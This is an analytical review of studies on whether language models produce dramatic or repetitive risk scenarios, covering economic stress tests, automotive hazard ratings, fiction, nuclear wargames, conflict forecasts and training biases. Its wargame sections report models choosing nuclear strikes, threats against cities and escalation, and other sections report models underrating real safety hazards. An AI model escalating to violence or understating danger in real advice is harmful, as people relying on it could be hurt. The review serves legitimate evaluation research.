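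Soleimani also tested whether the prose matched the numbers. A separate text classifier scored how severe each rationale sounded, and Soleimani correlated that score with growth relative to the forecast. A perfect match would give −1, because a worse crisis means lower growth. The correlation for GPT-5.6-luna was about −0.1, so tone accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in growth. Without the suggested ranges, it was almost exactly zero.

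The classifier may partly explain this result. It was a general-purpose tool that nobody had checked against expert readers, and it never classed a rationale as describing normal conditions. For contained crises, a statistical correction for the narrow range of the numbers made a weak link strong, though less so when Soleimani repeated the run. Even so, reading and approving the prose gives a risk committee little assurance about the figures in its capital plan.

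The number of severe scenarios a coder counts can depend on which part of each scenario they read. In the second experiment, a coder who read only the labels would rate almost all the scenarios as severe crises, but would rate them as fairly mild from the growth figures alone. Concrete anchors for severity guard against this discrepancy.

Individual scenarios were also unreliable, even when averages were stable. Soleimani ran GPT-5.6-luna twice with identical settings. Only 54% of the growth figures matched exactly, but the average shortfall was 3.85 points both times. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same average, but its spread within each tier was four to seven times as wide. Its arithmetic was also poor. In about 90% of its scenarios, at least one stated change was inconsistent with the stated level by more than half a point.

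### Hazard analysis on a worksheet

Engineers who analyze hazards often use a form that leaves little room for a story. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on such a form. The test used 1,000 of the paper's 3,000 cases, which came from real safety projects in the car industry.

Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that drives forward when it should not. Only the situation changes: the road, the weather, the speeds and the people nearby. The model first describes the hazardous event, the physical hazard and the people at risk. It then rates three things:

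- exposure, or how often cars are in such a situation
- severity, or how badly people could be hurt
- controllability, or how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm (a higher number means less control)

A lookup table in ISO 26262, the international standard for this kind of analysis, turns the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, calls only for normal quality management. Levels A to D call for increasingly strict safety measures.

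The errors in the descriptions were mostly omissions. The models nearly always named the right people at risk, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they scored only about 0.2 for matching the engineers' chain of events. They tended to leave out curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. In one case the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 meters ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle ahead. The model left out the distance even though the published summary of the case mentions it. The summary doesn't mention a hill, so the model may have had no way to know about the slope.

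The omitted details determine how dangerous the situation is, and leaving them out made the scenarios blander. Dramatization, by contrast, usually adds details, such as a name, a motive or a holiday weekend.

Some of the model's safety levels were too high and others were too low. In one case that the model exaggerated, a car is slowing down from 40 kilometers per hour at an intersection while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 meters ahead. At that initial speed, the car would cover the distance in about three seconds, which gives the driver some time to react. The engineers rated the event as easy to control and assigned level B. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated the event as very hard to control, which raised the level to D.

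Rating a hazard too low is more dangerous than rating it too high. When the models saw three worked examples and answered directly, they assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. When the prompt also asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. For cases rated C, the highest level the engineers assigned, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Wu and colleagues do not report how often the models exaggerated danger, but their accuracy figures suggest that it was common. Without written reasoning, the nine models chose the wrong level in about 70% of cases on average. Dangerous cases rated QM can account for at most 15 of those 70 percentage points. The rest were either cases rated too high or mix-ups among the higher levels. If most cases belonged in QM, as the paper's remark about a skewed distribution suggests, many of the errors were harmless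 situations rated as dangerous. When asked for written reasoning, the models missed far more real dangers, so the direction of the error depended partly on the prompt.

Exposure comes closest to a base rate, and the models were poor at it. Their best macro-F1 scores were 0.318 for exposure and 0.261 for the final safety level, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight. For controllability, a short set of fixed rules with no language model did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

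The test compared the models' ratings with engineers' judgments rather than accident counts. The engineers agreed on about 90% of the ratings before resolving their differences. The form supplied the malfunction, so the test can't show whether models dramatize when choosing which malfunctions to list. Wu and colleagues also cite trials of language models with two other methods: HAZOP, in which analysts go through a process asking what happens if a flow is too high, too low or reversed, and STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions. They describe this earlier work as mainly case studies or studies of particular systems.

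### The dull fiction of language models

Researchers who have measured how gripping language models' fiction is find it dull. This is evidence against the argument, sometimes made by people who suspect dramatization, that models prefer whatever makes a satisfying story, since that preference should make their fiction gripping.

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a story's tension by how hard its ending is to guess. They revealed the story one sentence at a time. At each point after the first tenth, a language model wrote 100 possible endings, and a second model judged how many matched the actual ending. A higher share of wrong guesses meant higher tension.

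| Source of the stories | Wrong guesses, whole story | Wrong guesses, last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Tell Me a Story (selected amateur fiction) | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| StoryStar (unselected amateur fiction) | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading language models | 63.0% | 21.5% |

The models' stories had the lowest tension of the four groups, and the gap was widest near the end. Human readers broadly agreed with the measure, but that check covered only six stories and five readers. A language model also made the guesses, and it might predict text from other language models more easily. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this concern and point out that the measure ranks the magazine's fiction above the amateur stories.

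Tension is low by default, but prompts can change that. When the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyze a well-made story and draw up a detailed plan before writing, the share of wrong guesses rose from 60.6% to 74.9%, close to the magazine's level.

These results weaken the claim that models write scenarios as skilled storytellers would, but the models may still dramatize, because a predictable story can also be extreme. For example, when a scenario opens with a dismissed engineer who still has his passwords, most readers can guess that he will use them. Writers have used this plot so often that it has little tension, but it is still violent.

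Earlier research found that model stories also tended to end well. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared film synopses written by people with synopses GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, genres and opening situations. Trained readers sorted the plots by how the hero's fortunes changed. Two patterns that end badly, a steady fall and a recovery followed by ruin, accounted for 23.9% of the human plots and 3.0% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax too early, which left little suspense for the second half.

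In the pilot by Fröhling and colleagues, over 90% of the outcomes were bad, although the previous result might lead a planner to expect risk scenarios that end well. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but what the models were asked to write probably explains much of the difference. Films usually end happily, whereas discussions of what a new technology will do to society are often gloomy. Tests of fiction are therefore a poor guide to what a model will write when asked to list risks.

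Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, had these early models write one-sentence planning scenarios about Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050, then mixed samples with sentences from published reports. Forty-two experts could not tell the two apart. They attributed the human-written scenarios to a machine nearly twice as often as to a human.

The experts judged only who had written each scenario, not how severe or likely it was. But the models repeated themselves across the three dates. GPT-4's sentences on ecology for 2030, 2040 and 2050 each read well alone, but all three predict that renewable hydrogen will become a major energy carrier by that date.

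## Whether models reach for violence in conflict scenarios

Attackers and wars were rare in the risk lists that Fröhling and colleagues collected. The evidence that models favor violence comes mainly from wargames in which models play national leaders in a crisis. These games usually work as follows:

1. A designer describes the countries, their forces, the dispute and what each leader stands to lose.
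2. On each turn, a model playing each leader reads the history so far and picks an action. Most games offer a fixed menu that runs from concessions to nuclear war. Strategists call such a menu an escalation ladder.
3. A program or another model works out the results and updates the situation.
4. The turns continue until one side wins or time runs out.

A game's transcript is an account of how a crisis could unfold, so planners can use it as a scenario. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, notes that models may also invent new branches of the story, judge the results of unclear moves and summarize the lessons. A model's wording then determines both what a leader attempts and what happens next. Matlin warns of "escalation-through-adjudication" and argues that no such game should inform planning without a documented case that this use is safe.

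The worry that models reach for violence in conflict scenarios became prominent in 2024, when Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races were common, and nuclear strikes were rare. Those models are now long out of date, but later researchers have reused and changed the design.

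### Nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent test. In each game, two players led nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

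On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The players had 30 actions to choose from: 8 concessions, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and 10 nuclear steps. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne assigned them.

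Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games (20 of 21). In 76% of the games, at least one player escalated to threatening the other side's cities. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a rule that simulates accidents raised to full nuclear war. No model chose a concession, even when losing.

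| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Average action score, no deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action score, with deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |

On Payne's scale, a full conventional assault scores 80, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward scores 175, and a single tactical nuclear strike scores 450. Threats against cities score 850 or more, so they appear to count as "tactical use or higher" even if nobody has used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such threats made before any nuclear use. The share of games with an actual strike may therefore be a little below 95%.

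GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. The other two models' average actions were nearly the same with and without a deadline.

But Payne also used different stories for the games with and without a deadline. In one deadline story, hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the government faced overthrow, and the briefing advised that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. There is some evidence that the deadline mattered, since GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the annihilation story that had no enforced deadline.

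The 95% figure also depends on counting games instead of choices. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, so it gave the models about 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. Small chances add up over that many choices. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of resulting in nuclear use, 96% of games would include it at least once. At 2% per choice, 47% of games would. Payne's counts imply that between about 4% and 11% of all choices were at the tactical level or higher. A planner who reads whole transcripts will therefore find nuclear use in nearly all of them, although the models chose something milder about nine times out of ten.

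### What the rules invite

Several of Payne's rules made escalation attractive:

- The player who took the more escalatory action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models.
- The briefings punished retreat. In the alliance story, looking weak would make allies defect. The annihilation story included the sentence "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction."
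- Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one.
- Accidents could only make an action more severe.

Models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules don't fully explain their behavior. In the alliance story, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same story for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

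A small experiment suggests that a player's goal strongly affects whether models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed states into a border crisis and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, that side had to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

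League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also changed two features of Payne's game at once, the menu and the assigned goals, so they can't tell which one mattered. They contrast their explanation with one from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text full of coercive strategy. Both explanations could be true, since a goal might bring out a tendency the model already learned. League and Dawson add that wargames also give human players a strong bias toward action, so aggression in a transcript isn't necessarily peculiar to models.

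Payne's own earlier work points the same way. For *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), he gave five models crises with three options and the same average payoff for each:

- Negotiating gained half a point for certain.
- Matching the opponent's move gave a 50% chance of one point.
- Escalating gave a 25% chance of two points.

The models escalated once in more than 700 English-language decisions. In a sports story with the same odds, they chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind, so risk aversion alone does not explain why they escalated so rarely.

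Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4. It almost never escalated when escalation had no higher average payoff, but it reached the tactical nuclear level in 12 of its 14 games when escalation won territory. The two tests differ in many other ways, including length and whether there was an opponent, but the results are hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency toward violence.

Language also affects how often models escalate. In a French version of one crisis, the models escalated in about 5% of decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

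### Single decisions without a score to win

In the largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to advise a government in 151 situations written by experts in international relations. The test had no opponent and no territory to gain. The team varied the country and the wording and gave each model each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

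Seventy-six of the situations concerned escalation and offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Since two of the five options were nuclear, random answers would have picked one of them 40% of the time.

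These results look far milder than Payne's partly because the two studies measured different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games with nuclear use on any turn. By the arithmetic above, even a 2% rate per choice would produce nuclear use in almost half of games as long as Payne's. Some real difference probably remains, because Payne's models opted for nuclear use in at least 4% of their choices. The scoring, the briefings and the presence of an opponent could all have contributed to it.

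Jensen and colleagues also measured how changes to the prompt affected the answers. Saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing the country had a larger effect, with an average share of 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

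That gap isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Some, such as Pakistan, threaten early use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample that the team read closely, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The models' answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was among the most escalatory models, yet 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A planner who runs a prompt only once may therefore get a nuclear threat that the same model would not give again.

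Fixed options might exaggerate the violence by leaving out what a model would otherwise advise. To check this, the team added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four of the benchmark's topics, they proposed 40 alternatives, mostly combinations or conditional versions of the listed options. Only one had a nuclear element. The fixed options therefore distorted the results somewhat, but they don't seem to have caused most of the threats.

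### Lowering escalation with small changes

If escalation were a deep preference, small changes to the set-up should make little difference. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this with the 2024 eight-nation, 14-day game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

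The researchers changed one thing at a time and ran each version ten times. Some versions changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
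| A summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to write down a strategy that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Models predictably escalate less when instructed to think about de-escalation. The reduction from lowering the temperature is more informative, because that change gives the model no hint of what the user wants. Part of the violence may therefore have been sampling noise. The scoring magnifies such noise, since a nuclear strike adds 60 points and a peace negotiation subtracts only two, so it takes thirty negotiations to offset one strike.

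The changes reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. By the last day, the average score was 11.1 in the unchanged game and about 6.5 in the two calmest versions. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear strikes fell from 0.08 per country per game to zero.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model in one game, and a method that works on Mistral-7B may work less well on a model that escalates for strategic reasons. The temperature result suggests that a planner who raises the temperature to get more varied scenarios may also get more violent ones.

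### From a violent move to a list of risks

None of these games shows that a model puts too much violence into a list of risks, because the designer has already chosen a military crisis, hostile sides and, in Payne's case, a menu of options that is one-third nuclear. The model chooses only how far to escalate. When a planner asks what could go wrong, the model must first choose which kinds of failure to mention.

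A model told to play an engineer dismissed by a water utility, and given ten kinds of sabotage to choose from, will probably pick one, even if it would leave sabotage off a list of ways the service could fail.

Good behavior in the benchmark is also weak evidence that a model's scenario sets are balanced. A model that plays a cautious president might still fill a list of risk scenarios with cyberattacks, because describing an attack is different from ordering one.

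The games matter more directly when planners use the transcripts themselves as scenarios of how crises develop. In a set made from Payne's 21 games, 20 would count as nuclear. Payne notes that no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use in the 80 years since the weapons appeared, but adds that this record is short and may owe something to luck, so the true chance is not zero. The set would still be badly skewed for a diplomat who wants to know how border disputes usually go, though it could suit a planner who wants to stress-test a chain of command.

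Few studies compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, but they cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who ran a US–China wargame without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The finding supports the suspicion about models' choices, but the study tested old models and did not involve lists of risks.

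A direct test would ask a model how a border dispute might develop, without giving it a role, goals or a menu of options, and compare the share of violent answers with the share of real disputes that turned violent. The International Crisis Behavior and Militarized Interstate Disputes datasets are both suitable for the comparison, and Jensen and colleagues drew on both when writing their situations.

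### Forecasts that follow a country's reputation

Forecasting is closer to what planners ask, because the model has to judge what will happen in a real country. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether conflict would escalate in 22 countries. Escalation was defined as deaths over the next 30 days exceeding 130% of the recent level. The prompts gave only the country's name and the period.

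Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. The main comparison used 660 cases, 30 for each country.

In the seven countries with the least coverage, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. Escalation occurred in 53, so Llama was wrong about three quarters of the time. In the four countries with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases. It was right in 115 but missed all five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel.

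Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. A country in a long war already has a high number of deaths, so its violent reputation is of little use in predicting escalation, which depends on whether next month will be worse than this one. Yet Llama gave the same answer every month for Burkina Faso, where deaths jumped in 10 of 30 cases, and for Myanmar, where they jumped in three.

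A country's reputation for conflict fits Llama's answers better than the number of news articles about it. Nemkova's country-by-country results imply that Llama also predicted escalation every time for Ukraine, Haiti and Israel, which had more coverage. It missed all eight escalations in Lebanon.

Part of this has a simpler explanation, since a forecaster who knows only a country's name has little reason to change the answer from month to month. So Nemkova reran the test with counts of conflict events from three earlier months. Llama no longer predicted escalation everywhere, but it correctly predicted only 21 of the 53 escalations in the thinly covered countries. GPT-4o predicted three of the five it had missed earlier.

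But overall, both models did worse with the counts. Their F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. A simple statistical model that was not given country names scored 0.402, though the comparison is not quite fair because it had better information, including recent deaths.

The errors went in both directions, which counts against a general bias toward violence. A planner who relied on these models would have prepared for too much escalation in Somalia and too little in Iran. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may use the evidence better, but the country's name also changed the answers of the much newer models in the nuclear benchmark. Planners can check for this by changing only the country in a prompt and asking whether what they know about the two places justifies any difference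 in the answers.

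## Why generated scenarios might favour the striking over the ordinary

Llama's conflict forecasts seemed to follow each country's reputation. Models learn reputations from text, and people write mostly about events that seem worth writing about, so skewed text is the most obvious possible cause when a scenario set is too dramatic. Other possible causes are the way models condense their training text, their limited ability to judge what is far-fetched, their post-training, and the planner's question. Each would produce different faults, and some could make a set duller.

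### Events that people bother to write about

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time".

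They also counted phrases such as "plane crash" and compared the counts with American accident figures for 2006. The last column shows the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions include crashes in other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows. Per crash, planes got roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as cars. Some of that attention is reasonable, because one plane crash can kill hundreds of people. A planner who weights crashes by expected loss would find a smaller distortion than one who weights them by frequency.

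Gordon and Van Durme say reporting bias arises because people leave out what their listeners already know and talk about what interests them. A worn pump bearing is recorded in a private maintenance log, if anywhere, while a poisoned water supply would make national news. But interesting events are not always bad. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Reporting bias is therefore a stronger reason to expect striking scenarios than gloomy ones.

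Fiction also misrepresents how people die. Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2024), in *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death*, sorted almost 60,000 film deaths from a fan-edited wiki and compared them with US deaths in 2021. The over-representation ratio below uses real deaths as the target.

| Cause of death | Share of film deaths | Share of US deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1.1% | 19.6% | 0.06 |
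| Cancer | 0.5% | 17.1% | 0.03 |
| Diabetes | 0% | 2.9% | 0 |
| Accidents | 2.1% | 6.4% | 0.33 |
| Suicide | 4.0% | 1.4% | 2.8 |
| Causes outside the leading ones | 92% | 24.9% | 3.7 |

Diabetes was also missing from the local newspaper that Lichtenstein and colleagues read in the 1970s. The paper's text describes accidents as over-represented, but its figures put them at a third of their real share. The last row presumably contains the shootings and stabbings, but Beauregard and colleagues do not break it down. Their study therefore shows that films under-represent common illnesses, but does not measure how much violence replaces them. Fans may also be more likely to record a spectacular death than a quiet one.

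A model does not simply repeat the frequencies in its training text, so these counts can't show for certain what it will write. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested which sentence in a pair was rated as more probable by five models without post-training, the newest from 2023. When one event was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), the models rated the possible one as more probable 96% of the time. When one event was merely unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), they rated the likely one as more probable 78% of the time, compared with 95% for people.

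Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation for why models are better at telling impossible events from possible ones than unlikely events from likely ones. Text contains many unlikely events but hardly any impossible ones, so a model gets less help in telling the unlikely from the likely. Another explanation is that verbs such as "bought" nearly always have a living subject, an easy pattern to learn that helps models recognise impossible events.

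Models can also overcome some of the bias. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because readers already assume bananas are yellow. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) acknowledges that models that handle both images and text still do well with colors. The paper finds more serious trouble with ideas that captions rarely express, such as what happened before a photograph was taken, and argues that larger models and more data do not fix it.

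The risk lists by Fröhling and colleagues also count against a simple version of the theory. Murder is common in web text, but few of the agents' risks involved crime or violence. A better test would measure how much each class of failure is over-represented in text and check whether the model's scenarios have the same pattern.

### What survives a summary

A model might also add drama when it condenses material. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested this with a version of the telephone game. They gave ChatGPT a story and asked for a shorter one, then gave it its own summary with the same request, for three steps in all. They ran five such chains in each of five experiments and counted which details survived. The main differences were:

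- Negative details, such as sitting beside a man with a nasty cold, survived more often than positive ones, by about 12 percentage points.
- Social details, such as a student's affair with a professor, survived more often than details such as the weather, by about 32 points.
- Warnings of injury from a product survived more often than other statements about it, by about 52 points.

The model also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. When a man in the story took an old woman's bag, the model was more likely to make him a thief than a helper.

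The gap for injuries is the largest, but it is weak evidence that the model favors drama. The model was summarizing advice for a friend who wanted to buy running shoes, and a careful human adviser would also keep the part about sprained ankles. A preference for threats also doesn't explain why a model would list sabotage over a burst main, since both are threats. The preference for social details fits that choice better, because sabotage by a dismissed engineer involves a grudge and a history with his employer, which an equipment failure lacks.

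This mechanism applies only when the model condenses existing material, so it matters most when a planner gives the model a log or a stack of incident reports. Suppose a utility's log holds 100 failures, ten of which involve a quarrel or a culprit. If the model's summary keeps 70% of those ten and 40% of the rest, it contains seven failures with a quarrel or a culprit and 36 others, so the share of such failures rises from 10% to about 16%. Summarizing the summary again might add little, because most of the change in the experiments came at the first step.

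The ChatGPT version dates from January 2023, and a newer model behaved differently. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100-step chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Emotional language faded, especially language expressing morally charged negative emotion. The study did not repeat the 2023 experiments, since it used different texts and asked the model to pass on the important parts. A disaster can also be described in unemotional language, as the agents' bureaucratic catastrophes showed.

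*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* offers a way to reconcile such results. It found that ChatGPT's retellings kept the emotional tone of the originals, and it suggests that a model might retain specific negative details while adding new material that balances them.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that expressions of uncertainty in a news story about library repairs had a half-life of one step, while the city's name survived all 100 steps in every chain. A scenario that starts with "this is unlikely, but" may therefore lose those words before it reaches a planner.

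### Far-fetched events in familiar words

A model that can't distinguish improbable events from impossible ones may present far-fetched scenarios as merely unlikely. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models without post-training on this distinction in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, using 154 pairs of English sentences and 57 pairs in Mandarin.

In the hardest comparison, the sentence about a possible event contained an off-topic word, while the sentence about an impossible event contained a word related to the topic. For example, a car might get a parking ticket from an explorer, which is unlikely but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible even though brakes are related to cars. No model did better than chance at rating the possible sentence as more probable, and the average was below chance. In a separate set of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the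 larger ones did no better.

If the same weakness affects scenarios, a story could seem probable because its words belong together. Passwords, alarms and chemical doses all fit a story about a water utility, even if the passwords don't give access to the dosing controls.

That goes well beyond what the experiment tested. Every impossible sentence put a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one, and planners seldom have to reject a scenario for that reason. The team also measured the probability the models assigned to sentences, rather than asking them questions. A model may assign a high probability to a sentence about a brake writing a ticket and still answer correctly when asked whether brakes write tickets. The 78% score for telling likely from unlikely events is more relevant to planners, though those models are old as well.

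This weakness also doesn't favor severe events in particular. For example, a scenario in which a spare part arrives before anyone has made it is impossible but not dramatic.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

During post-training, human raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. The model then repeats a few typical answers where many would be acceptable, a problem known as mode collapse.

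Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The reward is the score that raters' preferences imply for an answer, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose several answers are equally good and raters reward only familiarity, so that the reward is α times the logarithm of the old probability. The formula becomes:

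new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

Any exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. In the invented example below, a model writes one failure scenario for the water utility, with α/β = 2 and therefore an exponent of 3.

| Scenario | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack | 40% | 64% |
| Burst main | 30% | 27% |
| Drought | 20% | 8% |
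| Dam burst during a hostage-taking | 10% | 1% |

The training makes the best-known disaster more common and nearly eliminates the most extreme one. A planner who asked for a scenario ten times would get about six ransomware attacks. But if the burst main had started at 40% and the ransomware attack at 30%, the same training would have made the set more ordinary. Typicality bias strengthens whatever was already most familiar, so it makes a set more dramatic only if something else, such as reporting bias, has already made a dramatic event the most likely.

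Separate evidence suggests that the scoring favors familiar words. Developers usually train a reward model to imitate the raters, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten such models on one-word answers. When the question asked for the best thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words. Common words also tend to be more positive, and after a correction for that, the effect was clear in only two of the ten. When the question asked for the worst thing, it was clear in eight.

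The cause of mode collapse is still disputed. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists "sharpening" as a rival explanation, in which training concentrates a model on answers it was already likely to give, regardless of raters' tastes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which studies stock names such as "Elara", cites an experiment in which Liu traced the cause to training on preferences, not to the earlier training on example answers. Skobelev and colleagues report that different model families lose the most variety at different stages of training.

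Mode collapse is not universal. Skobelev and colleagues compared the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two human answers match. On survey questions, matches were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely for three of four small models as for people. On programming tasks, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's answers were more varied than those of the human programmers.

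Generated scenarios can be repetitive, as the agents' risk lists and GPT-4's hydrogen forecasts were. Neither study compared the model with a version from before post-training, so typicality bias is only one possible explanation. Typicality bias could also explain why models' fiction has predictable plots.

Requesting scenarios one at a time may make the repetition worse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that models can correctly describe a distribution of answers and still fail to reproduce it when each answer comes from a separate call. A model might therefore describe burst mains as common and still generate a ransomware scenario on each request.

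### What the question asks for

The simplest explanation is that someone who asks "What could go wrong?" wants to hear about failures worth mentioning. Gordon and Van Durme cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more. A consultant asked this by a utility's engineers would probably not start with worn bearings, because the engineers already know about them. A model trained on such conversations might leave out the bearings too, even if it can accurately estimate how often they fail.

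In that case the list is a reasonable answer to a different question from the one the planner meant to ask. The explanation would not hold if the model still wrote about sabotage when asked for the most common failures.

In scenario-generation experiments, changing the instructions affected the share of risks in the Futures Wheel lists, the depth of the economic crises in Soleimani's study and the outcome of the border dispute in League and Dawson's. None of these experiments compared asking "what could go wrong" with asking "what usually goes wrong", so it is unknown how much that difference in wording matters.

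### Severity or sameness

The causes differ in the faults they predict and in how closely anyone has tied them to scenarios.

| Cause | Severity | Sameness | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | Higher, where severe events attract attention | Higher, if a few famous events dominate the text | Word counts, film deaths, sentence pairs |
| Selective retention | Higher in the 2023 tests; a newer model muted emotion | No clear prediction | Summaries and retellings |
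| Confusing improbable with impossible | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Sentence pairs |
| Typicality bias | Depends on which event is most familiar | Higher | Raters' choices, reward models |
| The request | Higher or lower, depending on the wording | Higher, if the wording admits few kinds of failure | Generated scenarios, though not this exact comparison |

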